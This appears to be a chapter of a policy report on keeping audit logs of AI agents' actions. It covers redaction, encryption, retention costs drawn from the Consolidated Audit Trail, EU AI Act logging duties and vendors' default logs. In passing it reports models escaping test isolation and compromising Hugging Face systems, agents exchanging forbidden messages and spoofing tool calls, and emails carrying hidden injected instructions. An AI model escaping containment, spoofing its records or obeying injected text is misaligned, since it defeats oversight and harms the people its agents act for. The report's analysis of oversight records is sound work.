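### Removing private details before storage

Redaction at capture means that software removes private details before they reach the log, so nobody can steal or subpoena them from it. However, the software has to recognize those details first, and anything it removes by mistake can't be recovered from the log.

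Some of the longest experience with removing personal details from text comes from medical records. *Automated De-identification of Free-Text Medical Records* (Neamatullah et al., 2008) describes a program that removed names, dates, places and similar details from nurses' notes. It caught an estimated 94% of them in notes that weren't used to develop it. Newer software does better on many kinds of text, but even a small failure rate matters when a log contains many private details. If a log contains 50 and the software has a 94% chance of catching each one independently, the chance that it catches all of them is about 5% (0.94^50). At 99%, the chance is about 61%.

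The program also deleted text that wasn't private, which made up about a quarter of its deletions in the notes used to develop it. In an agent's log, the same mistake could destroy evidence. A filter that mistook "€400 in total" for an account detail would erase the traveler's spending limit, the most important fact in the case.

Text can contain clues to a person's identity even after every name is removed. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to guess Reddit users' location, age, income and other personal details from their comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. One comment mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic maneuver that pointed to Melbourne. Running the text through an anonymization tool first did not prevent the guessing. Models have become much better since, so redacted text is probably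 easier to trace now.

Redaction at capture suits secrets that have a recognizable form and little value as evidence. A card number has a standard length and a check digit, and the payment service's reference number can replace it in the record. Passwords that the agent's software supplies are even easier to redact, because the software can match their exact text. Emails and instructions may turn out to be evidence, so it would be better to encrypt them than to redact them.

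### Codes that still point to a person

Replacing a person's name with a code (a pseudonym) keeps their records linked, but it protects them only if the records themselves don't reveal who they are. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each user's name with a number. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, who lived in Georgia, from her searches for local businesses and people who shared her surname.

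AOL's mistake was to give each person one code for three months of searches. If the code had changed with every search, the reporters would have had much less information for identifying anyone. Changing a person's code for every task has a similar effect in agents' logs, although a single long task may still reveal enough to identify them.

The code should be random rather than a hash of the person's email address, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A plain hash of a tax number has the same weakness. Company A would need to keep the table that links codes to people separate from the logs, as the CAT does with its TIDs, so that an attacker would have to break into two systems to link the logs to people.

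### Encrypting fields and destroying keys

With field-level encryption, the software encrypts each sensitive part of a record separately. An auditor who checks spending limits could get the key to the amounts without the key to the emails. A thief who copied the whole store but none of the keys could read only the parts left in plain text.

Separate keys also make deletion easier. Suppose Company A encrypts everything private about the Vienna trip with a key used for nothing else. To delete the data, it destroys that key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on backup tapes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepts this method, which it calls cryptographic erase, for wiping storage devices under suitable conditions.

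The method also solves a problem with tamper-evident logs. Deleting an email from a hash chain would break the chain, and an auditor couldn't tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. If the chain covers the encrypted text, Company A can destroy the key without changing any entries. The auditor could still verify that an email had been logged and that nobody had replaced it, but couldn't read it.

Destroying the key may not remove all access to the data, because someone may have copied the key or saved the decrypted email elsewhere. A hash of the original text can also survive the deletion, and anyone who has the hash could recover a short entry, such as an amount, by guessing. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, provided that Company A destroys the number along with the key.

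Encryption also doesn't protect records from someone authorized to use the key. The company could require two people to approve each decryption and limit how many records one request can open. A limit of 100 tasks a day would hardly hinder an investigator with a single complaint, but a thief with her password would need more than 27 years to read the records of a million tasks.

The table applies these methods to the Vienna booking.

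| Information | What the log would keep | What an investigator would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The traveler's name | A random code for this task | The link to her other trips, unless Company A supplies it |
| The limit, including "in total", and the price | Plain text | Nothing |
| The hotel and dates | "Hotel, two nights", with the details encrypted | The ability to search for a hotel without a key |
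| Card number | The payment service's reference | Nothing, as long as the payment service keeps its record |
| Hotel account password | The name of the account used | Whether the agent sent the right password |
| Her brother's email | A message number and the time Agent A read it, with the text encrypted | The text, once the key is gone |

The encrypted email would matter if, for example, it contained hidden instructions that changed what Agent A passed on. The investigator could then ask for that one message. She wouldn't need to open the colleague's message about his divorce unless something in the log suggested it was also relevant.

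### Studying many logs without reading them

A researcher or regulator who wants to find patterns across a million tasks usually doesn't need to read any one of them. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) uses a model to summarize conversations without private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a short description of each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see descriptions such as "help with job applications" and the size of each group.

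In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That figure doesn't measure how well Clio protects people's privacy. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though the individual conversations looked harmless. An agent that holds and releases thousands of rooms would leave a similar pattern.

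Clio's safeguards depend on models following instructions, so a private detail could still get through. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to published figures. Suppose Company B reports 90,000 room holds in a month, and one traveler can account for at most three of them. The company could add noise from a Laplace distribution that changes the total by 30 on average. Including or leaving out any one traveler would then change the probability of any published total by at most about 11%. A regulator would still see a suspicious number of holds, because 30 is small compared with 90,000.

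The same noise would protect the privacy of two travelers near a particular clinic by making a count of them meaningless. But the protection weakens each time a traveler appears in another report. After twelve monthly reports, the 11% limit grows to a factor of about 3.3. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot conversations as well as to counts.

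Neither method removes the need to protect the logs, because both start from the original data, but fewer people have to read them.

### When a court stops deletion

Privacy promises often depend on deleting data, but a court can forbid the deletion. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, partly over ChatGPT's reproduction of their articles. The publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

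OpenAI had told users that it normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep them indefinitely, although almost none of the users had anything to do with the lawsuit. It covered the free and personal versions of ChatGPT and most business use through OpenAI's programming interface. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements, for whom OpenAI stored no logs. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but the district judge upheld it in June.

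The parties later agreed that OpenAI could stop preserving new chats from September 26, 2025, except those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected because it wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only relevant conversations. The district judge rejected its objections in January 2026, noting that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users.

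The publishers legitimately needed logs to measure how often ChatGPT copied articles, but a random sample was enough. If the court had ordered a sample at the start, OpenAI could have kept deleting most users' chats.

An agent company should be technically able to preserve only selected records before it is sued. If each task's records have their own encryption key, Company B can save the records of the disputed Vienna booking and keep destroying the keys to other people's records. When a court asks for a random sample, Company B can choose tasks by their trace identifiers without reading the records. It could give the sample's keys to a neutral party and delete its own copies of the keys, so that neither side could read the records until the court allowed it.

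Company B should also state in its privacy notice that it can't always delete the traveler's data after 30 days, so that she knows this before she connects her mailbox.

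## How long to keep records and what it costs

Every extra month that Company B keeps its logs adds to the storage bill and to what a hacker could steal. But if it deletes them too soon, someone who discovers harm later will have no evidence. The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) required six years of data, but the CAT now keeps most data for three years, mainly to save money.

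### A forecast that missed by a factor of four

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that running the central database would cost about $55.8 million a year. The SROs first budgeted over $248 million for 2025, then cut that to $228 million in May and $188 million in November. Their 2026 budget is about $156 million, still almost three times the estimate.

The main reason is the volume of records. According to the SEC, the plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the CAT took in more than ten times as many events in 2024. Figures from the self-regulatory organizations (SROs) in the Federal Register (2025) show that cloud computing fees hardly changed as the volume grew.

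| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Cloud fees per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

Dividing the entire first 2025 budget by the number of events in 2024 gives roughly $1.60 per million events. This figure is crude because the budget and the events come from different years, and it leaves out what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their own reports. The same calculation for the 2016 forecast gives about $3.80 per million records, so each event probably costs less than half what the SEC expected. The forecast was wrong because the SEC badly underestimated the number of events.

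### What drove the cost, and which cuts helped

Much of the growth came from options. A market maker may quote prices for thousands of options and has to revise them whenever the underlying stocks move, so it cancels nearly all of its quotes without trading. SEC staff counted a median of 8.8 billion options quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. Market makers' quotes make up about 98% of the events on options exchanges and 44% of the CAT's total transaction volume.

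The $188 million budget included $122 million for cloud services and $54 million for the company that operates the database. Storage accounted for 32% to 41% of monthly cloud fees in mid-2025, or about a quarter of the whole budget. Much of the remaining cloud spending paid for processing, such as linking orders and fixing those links when reports arrived late.

The system for customer information contained no orders, yet it cost about $24.5 million a year in operator's fees and another $6.5 million to $9 million in cloud fees. The SROs considered abolishing it, along with the codes that identify customers, but settled for a smaller cut after industry groups said abolition would create compliance costs for brokers.

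The first big saving came from a December 2024 amendment that let the operator stop linking market makers' options quotes and store them more cheaply. The SROs expected this to save $20 million in the first year and now project about $30 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved a larger package. Its largest saving, $23.5 million to $32 million a year, should come from storing data for less time. Reducing the relinking of late reports should save the second most, $12.5 million to $17 million, even though the SEC insisted on keeping a quarterly run. None of the other cuts to cloud services saves more than $6 million.

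regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) gives the SEC's estimate for the whole package as $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Only $19.4 million to $24.1 million of that seems to be new, because the SEC had already allowed many of the same cuts in September 2025.

### Three years, six months or 15 days

The new rules set different storage periods for different data. The middle column shows the temporary relief from September 2025, which the SEC set out in *Reducing the Operating Costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail*.

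| Data | Original plan | September 2025 | March 2026 | Yearly saving from the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most orders and trades | 6 years | 5 years, in cheaper storage after 3 | 3 years | $8.8–12 million |
| Options market makers' quotes | 6 years | 1 year | 6 months | $9.2–12.4 million |
| Copies of the public feed of options quotes | 6 years | 5 years | 6 months | $3.7–5 million |
| Interim copies, before final corrections | 6 years | 15 days | 15 days | $1.9–2.6 million |

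The interim copies were the easiest to give up, since the SROs hadn't used them for regulation once in five years. The three-year limit is harder to defend. The SROs pointed out that only 750 of 38,028 requests (2%) in the main search tool between January and November 2025 concerned trades more than three years old. But those trades dated from before late 2022, and the transaction database wasn't fully working until December 2021, so most of the older data came from an unfinished system. The figure also excludes data that regulators extracted in bulk.

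The SEC acknowledges that regulators need older data, because the time limit for securities fraud cases is generally five years. Regulators can save their own copies before the CAT deletes the originals, or request records from exchanges and brokers. Saving copies creates more databases to protect, and requests will work for only some data. Exchanges must keep their own records for at least five years, but brokers may discard some of theirs after three, so an investigator who learns of a fraud in the fourth year after it happened may find the exchange's records but not all of the broker's.

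SIFMA suggested moving old data to slower, cheaper storage instead of deleting it. The September 2025 arrangement did this for the fourth and fifth years, and by the SROs' figures it would have achieved about 80% of the saving from deletion. Deletion saves only about $2 million a year more, which seems too little to justify losing the data when the budget is $156 million. That difference would grow with trading volumes, however, and the SEC considered the loss of data acceptable.

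Deleting market makers' quotes after six months also makes manipulation harder to investigate. The CAT keeps the resulting trades but no longer links them to any quote. If a market maker used quotes to mislead other traders, as in the spoofing example, the evidence would be in the canceled quotes, and after six months an investigator would have to get those from the exchange.

### Who pays for the audit trail

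At first the SROs paid for the CAT themselves, expecting to recover much of the money from brokers. In 2020 the SEC set four deadlines for finishing the system and reduced what the SROs could recover if they missed them.

In 2023 the SEC approved a fee on each trade. *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the current version, which splits the cost evenly among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or other SRO responsible for the trade. Brokers therefore pay two-thirds directly and could pay more if exchanges raise their own fees to cover the last third.

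In July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit vacated the 2023 order because the SEC hadn't explained why it let exchanges pass their share on to brokers and had left the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. According to the SEC, the court didn't object to the three-way split, which the challengers hadn't contested as unreasonable. The CAT stopped billing brokers in November 2025, days before the ruling took effect, and the SROs' joint company warned of "significant uncertainty regarding the continued operation of the CAT".

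In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar funding model, with a new provision on direct pass-through fees. The American Securities Association and others challenged the model in the same court that month. It expires on March 31, 2028, unless public funding replaces it sooner, which the SEC has since proposed, according to Legis1.

The fee for each trade is tiny. One Federal Register notice (2026) covers budgeted costs from May to December 2026, and another gives the rate as $0.000001 per share, with options converted into equivalent shares. At that rate, a broker that buys 10,000 shares for a customer owes one cent.

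The fee depends only on completed trades, although quotes that never lead to a trade cause much of the cost. The 2016 plan would have charged brokers partly by the number of messages they sent. A levy on agents would involve the same choice. If Agent B places 90,000 room holds and makes 2,000 bookings, a fee per booking would ignore the 88,000 holds that took up space in the database without leading to a booking. A fee per record would be fairer, but Company B could then pay less by recording less. One solution is to charge by the number of requests that hotels and payment services report receiving. Leaving each company to store its own logs is simpler still, because each then pays for the volume it creates.

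### Storing a billion tool calls a day

Nobody publishes a reliable count of agents' tool calls, so any storage estimate depends on assumptions. If agents make a billion calls a day and each produces 20 kilobytes of data, about ten pages of plain text, they would generate 20 terabytes a day, or 7.3 petabytes a year. Keeping three years of records would take 22 petabytes, less than 3% of the 820 to 830 petabytes that the SROs projected for the CAT in 2025.

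Suppose also that one kilobyte of each call is the structured record, including hashes, and the other 19 are content such as emails and web pages. The table is for a system that has run for three years, at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month.

| Policy | Data held | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for three years | 21,900 TB | $5.3 million |
| Keep records for three years and content for 90 days | 2,800 TB | $670,000 |
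| The same, but keep the content of 1% of calls for three years because of an incident | 3,000 TB | $720,000 |
| Keep records and hashes for three years, and no content | 1,100 TB | $260,000 |

Even under the most expensive policy, storage costs about $14 per million calls, which is very little compared with the cost of running the models. A real system would cost several times more because it would also need backups, security, staff and a way to search the data. Judging by the CAT, storage might be a quarter of the total.

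The 20-kilobyte assumption is the most likely to be wrong, because some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. If every call included a 500-kilobyte screenshot, the first policy would require about 570 petabytes and cost roughly $137 million a year.

Careless logging can have a similar effect with plain text. An agent's software typically sends the model the whole history of the task at every step. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 20 kilobytes, the history is one megabyte by the end, but a log that saves the full history at every step will contain 25.5 megabytes, nearly all of it repetition. The software should store each item once and refer to it afterwards by its hash.

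The second and third policies look like the best value, because keeping content longer after an incident adds only about 7% to the cost. The extension could start automatically when a customer complains, a payment exceeds its limit, or two companies' logs don't match. Like a preservation notice, it should apply to every company in the chain and end on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. But it can save only content that still exists. If the traveler first notices the €620 charge on day 91, Company B will have the amount and the limit but may have deleted the messages that explain them.

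### How long harm takes to surface

How long to keep records depends heavily on the type of harm. In a simple model, people discover a constant fraction of the remaining cases each day and half of all cases within m days, where m varies by type of harm. The share still undiscovered after t days is then 2^(−t/m).

For an agent that overcharges a card, the median time to discovery, m, might be 30 days. One case in eight would still be undiscovered after 90 days. For a hiring agent that unfairly rejects older applicants, m might be two years, because each applicant sees only her own rejection. A 90-day limit would be too short for 92% of these cases. Six months, the minimum the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems, would be too short for 84%, and three years for 35%. These medians are invented, but no single retention period could suit both agents.

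The records that investigators need for longest are often small. If employers' agents handled ten million job applications a year, each with 100 kilobytes of text including the agent's assessment, the records would total one terabyte a year. Storing five years' worth would cost about $100 a month at the same price. Screenshots and web pages from routine shopping take up far more space, but most are no longer useful once the customer can no longer dispute the charge.

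Privacy is the main argument against keeping job applications for a long time. If an employer keeps them for three years instead of 90 days, a single breach could expose about 12 times as many people. The employer could reduce this risk by keeping the full text of a random sample and only short records of the rest. In a sample of 5,000 applications, half of them from older applicants, a five-percentage-point difference in rejection rates would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The sample would reveal a bias of that size, but most rejected applicants could not prove what happened in their own case. Where the law gives people several years to challenge a decision, the employer should keep the full record for that long, encrypted with a separate key for each applicant.

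Prompts, settings and tool definitions should be kept as long as any record that refers to them. They take up little space: a 10-kilobyte prompt that changes every day adds up to less than four megabytes a year. Even a model with a trillion parameters fits in a terabyte or two, which would cost $20 to $40 a month to store. Running it again for an investigator is much more expensive, because it needs specialized hardware and software that still works with the old version. It would therefore be reasonable to require developers to keep a retired model for years, but not to require them to run it unless a serious case depends on it.

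## What current rules and company practice provide

If the traveler complained about her hotel today, few rules would have required Company A or Company B to record what their agents did for her. The European Union has passed a logging duty, but it won't apply until December 2027, and it covers only AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. American financial firms already have strict record-keeping duties that cover some of what agents do. Elsewhere, the available records depend mostly on the default settings of the companies' software.

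### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it once it is on sale, and let deployers monitor how it operates. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

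Article 12 specifies log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that recognize faces. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent has no such list, so it could log every document the agent read, or only the final score for each applicant, and argue that either was enough to identify risks. Zhao similarly criticizes the article for requiring logs without establishing which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

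Bengio and colleagues compared guidance from several countries and see regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act only partly fits this description, because it requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tampering or full reconstruction.

Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, which can mean five years or more.

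Both duties cover only logs "under their control". If a hiring agent runs on the provider's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep. If a third company hosts the agent, the provider and the employer might each claim the logs are under someone else's control. The contract between them should therefore state who keeps the logs.

Authorities can obtain the logs from the provider under Article 21 of the EU AI Act if they give reasons for the request (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and deployers must also cooperate with them. A rejected job applicant doesn't get the logs, but an employer that uses a high-risk system to help decide on her application must tell her so, and she can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The duty to tell her solves part of the problem of people never learning that an agent was involved.

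Under the EU's general data protection law, the traveler already has the right to request a copy of her personal data from Company A, normally within a month and free of charge. The copy should include her instruction and the booking, but probably not Company B's commission policy. To answer a request from her, Company B would first need to work out which of its coded records were hers.

### Later dates and a new investigator

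The logging duty was due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duty will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which are used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers fixed them. The duties will therefore start even if the standards are late, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out.

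Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit in time exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without the required logs. How long agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether a new underlying model or system prompt counts as a significant change. If it does, few will stay exempt for long, because developers replace models every few months.

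The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This would cover agents that OpenAI or Anthropic builds on its own models, with exceptions such as systems provided by banks and police forces. National authorities supervise companies that rent a model, as Company B does, and employers that use OpenAI's agent. An investigation into one applicant's rejection could therefore involve two authorities, each with access to different logs.

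The AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain it, and retain all the data needed to assess compliance. Its officials can enter business premises and copy records. A company that resists faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, a limit similar to the one on CAT data.

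These powers are strong, but the six-month minimum for keeping logs could undermine them. The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement, but if it first learns of a problem in the seventh month, the company may have lawfully deleted the logs before a retention order arrives. When a national authority asks the AI Office to step in, the office has up to four months just to announce whether it will. Sending the company a preservation notice at the same time as the request would be an easy fix.

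### Which agents count as high-risk

Agents that book hotels, shop, write software or answer email generally fall outside the high-risk class unless someone intends them for a listed use. The Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so they have no duty to keep logs.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system by everything its provider publishes about it, including instructions, terms of service and advertising. If these present an agent as suitable for almost any task and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent would count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants.

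In the Vienna booking, Agent B only books hotels, so it falls outside the high-risk class. Agent A is a general assistant, and if Company A advertises it for "anything you need", Agent A might, oddly, have to keep logs of hotel bookings because somebody could use it for hiring. The guidelines are a draft for consultation and would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

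A company can't avoid the classification by splitting an agent into parts. According to Gowling WLG, also a law firm, the draft treats connected AI systems as a single system, so companies must assess a group of connected agents as a whole. If an employer screens applicants with an assistant whose developer has ruled out its use in hiring, the employer can legally become the provider, with all the provider's duties.

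### Unfinished standards

Providers will look to technical standards for the details that Article 12 leaves out. The two main candidates are prEN 18229-1, a European draft that covers logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on AI system logging. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, wrote in July that the committee had not yet published the AI Act standards.

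Agents use so many tools that a common format will be hard to agree on. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The study found them in public software repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to other programs.

Sharif's draft on agent audit trails proposes one format. A separate IETF working group's draft, AIMS, covers how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. As Zhao describes it, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, which include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect. A record of Agent B's payment could therefore leave out both the hotel and the €620. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, does ask for such details.

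AIMS is better on human approval. It requires a click on "confirm" to be backed by a matching permission from the server that controls access, as the auditor does in the law firm example.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST, the US standards institute, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. Its cybersecurity center also published a paper on agents' identity and authorization. According to Bengio and colleagues, the paper argues that the benefits of agents depend on being able to identify them and control their permissions. The paper's questions for the public include how agents could log their actions in a way others can verify, and how to connect each action to a person's authorization. Those are the right questions, but NIST is still collecting answers to them, and its guidance is voluntary.

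Two NIST drafts from 2026 cover related topics, but neither would give an investigator a record of what a deployed agent did on a particular day. NIST AI 300-1, the documentation draft mentioned earlier, covers only datasets and models. NIST AI 200-2 deals with evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure a proxy for what people care about.

### Financial records that already cover agents

SEC rules require brokers to record every order they receive, whether or not it leads to a trade. The record includes the order's terms, any change or cancellation, the account, and the times the broker received and entered the order. Under the storage rule described earlier, brokers must keep these records for at least three years. They must keep business communications for the same period, including any email a broker's agent sends a customer about her account.

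These rules were written for people and conventional software, and some fit agents poorly. A broker must record who entered an order for a customer, or note that the customer entered it electronically. If a customer gives her login to an agent, the broker could truthfully record all the agent's orders as her own electronic orders. Separate accounts for agents, like the ones Robinhood offers, make it possible to tell the agent's orders from the customer's.

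In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to limit their access to systems, and where a person should check the work. For generative AI in general, it mentioned logging prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was used and when.

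This is close to the list of records an investigator would want, including the settings. But the report's suggestions create no new legal duties, so FINRA can't enforce them. Its supervision rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a broker whose agent caused harm might struggle to show that it had supervised the agent if it kept no logs of the agent's activity.

### Hiring records in California and guidance in Asia

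California goes further than the AI Act on hiring. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the data that went into a decision, the results, and data used to customize the system. The rule doesn't mention agents, but it would cover one that ranks applicants. In the earlier example of a biased hiring agent, where half of all cases come to light within two years, 84% would come to light after a six-month retention period had ended, compared with 25% after a four-year period.

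Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Bengio and colleagues report that more recent guidance from a national standards committee asks operators of large-model services to log both system and user activity. China's computer emergency response center recommends a complete log audit mechanism for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The country's internet regulator also wants a central platform where anyone dealing with an agent could look up its developer, declared capabilities and certification.

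With such a registry, Hotel 2 could find out whose agent keeps holding its rooms, which it can't learn from logs alone. The registry wouldn't contain records of the holds themselves. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents similarly treats identity as the basis for tracking what each agent does and establishing who is accountable.

### What agent platforms record by default

Large developers broadly agree on what a good log contains. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's published approach to agent security includes logging inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and, where feasible, reasoning. Google also warns that the logs are a target for attackers and need their own protection. OpenAI has recommended giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, so they can check its work afterwards without approving every step.

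The products vary more than the recommendations do. The table shows default settings from the companies' own documentation in 2025 and early 2026. Companies often change these settings.

| Product | What it recorded | Default retention | What it left out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Full transcripts, on the user's computer | 30 days | Nothing major, but the user could edit or delete the files |
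| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | User, time and files consulted | 180 days | The text of prompts and replies, which Microsoft stored separately |
| Amazon's CloudTrail | Requests to Amazon's cloud services | 90 days in the built-in history | Calls to customers' agents, unless the customer switched them on |
| Google Cloud audit logs | Administrative changes; access to data if switched on | 400 days for changes, 30 days for data access | Most data access |

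None of these default retention periods was designed around the AI Act. Even Copilot's 180 days would fall just short of the Act's six-month minimum for a high-risk use, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. Customers can usually pay for longer storage or export the data to their own systems.

Exports can also omit important information. Claude Code could send a company a stream of events that included each tool's result and whether a person had approved the call or a standing setting had allowed it, which is unusually good evidence about human approval. But the stream recorded only the length of the user's prompts, not their text, unless the company changed the default. An investigator would then learn that somebody had approved a deletion, but not what the user had originally asked for.

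By default, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents recorded model outputs, tool calls and handovers between agents. Customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from retaining any data could not use this tracing. Unless they built their own logs, they had no such record of what their agents did.

The largest omission involved Cowork, an office agent that Anthropic offered to business customers in early 2026. Anthropic stored its history on users' own computers. It warned that company-wide audit logs and data exports didn't capture Cowork's activity, and told customers not to use the product for regulated work. A product that could change a worker's files therefore had a weaker central record than an ordinary chat.

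Kainan and Hershman find that the software running coding agents typically keeps full transcripts, but that these usually don't identify the finished work they led to. Their log format has separate optional fields for the model a company requested and the model that responded.

### Whether outsiders can check the logs

Amazon's CloudTrail comes closest to the tamper-evident logs described earlier. If a customer turns on validation, Amazon produces a signed file every hour with the hashes of that hour's logs, and each file refers to the one before. Amazon produces a file even when there were no logs, so a missing file is noticeable. An outsider who obtained the files and Amazon's public key could detect a later change. But the logs only cover requests to Amazon's services, so they wouldn't record a booking on a hotel's website.

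Even a large supplier's log can be incomplete without anyone noticing. In August 2025 Zack Korman, a security specialist, reported that Microsoft's Copilot could summarize a file without leaving a record of having read it if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault but didn't tell customers that their older logs might have gaps. A company that checked those logs after an employee left could have wrongly concluded that the employee had never seen a confidential document.

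Services can now check some agents' identities more easily. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs each web request it sends, and the network company Cloudflare offers websites a way to verify signed agents, according to Bengio and colleagues. A hotel that stored these signatures would have good evidence that a booking request came from ChatGPT's agent, but it wouldn't know which user had asked for the room or what they had authorized.

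Outside reviewers have occasionally examined agent logs in bulk. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they weren't supposed to share, and found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The review suggests that outsiders can learn a lot from transcripts but shouldn't take every tool call in them at face value. Customers and people harmed by an agent rarely get that kind of access.

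The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published by academic researchers in February 2026, is the most systematic survey of what companies disclose. It examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

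The index is less precise about logs. Twelve of the 30 agents gave users no way to monitor usage, or only notified them when they reached a limit. For many business products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could follow an individual run step by step. Some of those products may have good logs that only paying customers can see, so the figures measure disclosure better than logging. Customers comparing products before buying have the same difficulty.

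### Rules and practice side by side

The table compares these rules and practices with the parts of a record-keeping regime.

| Part | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | US broker rules | California and China | NIST and IETF drafts | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Events relevant to risk and monitoring; fields listed only for biometric identification | Every order, and business communications | Hiring decisions (California); network activity (China) | AIMS lists the action without its details | Often detailed, with some agents missing |
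| Settings | No required version in each log entry | Tracking model versions suggested | Data used to customize hiring systems (California) | Models and datasets; whole systems later | Varies; prompts often absent from exports |
| Linkage between companies | None | The CAT, for orders only | Agent registry proposed (China) | Work on agent identity | Signed web requests from some agents |
| Integrity | Nothing specific | Unerasable storage or a full change history | Nothing specific to agents | Tamper evidence in AIMS | Signed logs on some cloud platforms |
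| Access | Authorities, on a reasoned request | SEC and SROs | Authorities in an investigation | Left to others | Mostly the paying customer |
| Privacy | General data protection law | Sector rules | General privacy law | Little on log contents | Redaction, local storage or no retention |
| Retention | At least six months | Usually three years or more | Four years (California); six months (China) | Left to others | Often 30 to 180 days |

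The most serious gap is in linking records across companies. A company has its own reasons to log what its agent does, such as fixing faults and answering customers, and its logs will probably improve without a law. It has much less reason to pass a shared identifier to the next company or to record the one it received. No rule in the table requires this outside securities trading, so someone investigating the Vienna booking would still have to match several companies' logs by time and amount.

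An almost equally important gap is that none of these rules requires anyone to compare an agent's log with the records of the services it used. The Copilot case shows how long an omission can go unnoticed without that comparison. The AI Act lets authorities demand a provider's log, but they could receive an incomplete one that passes all their checks.

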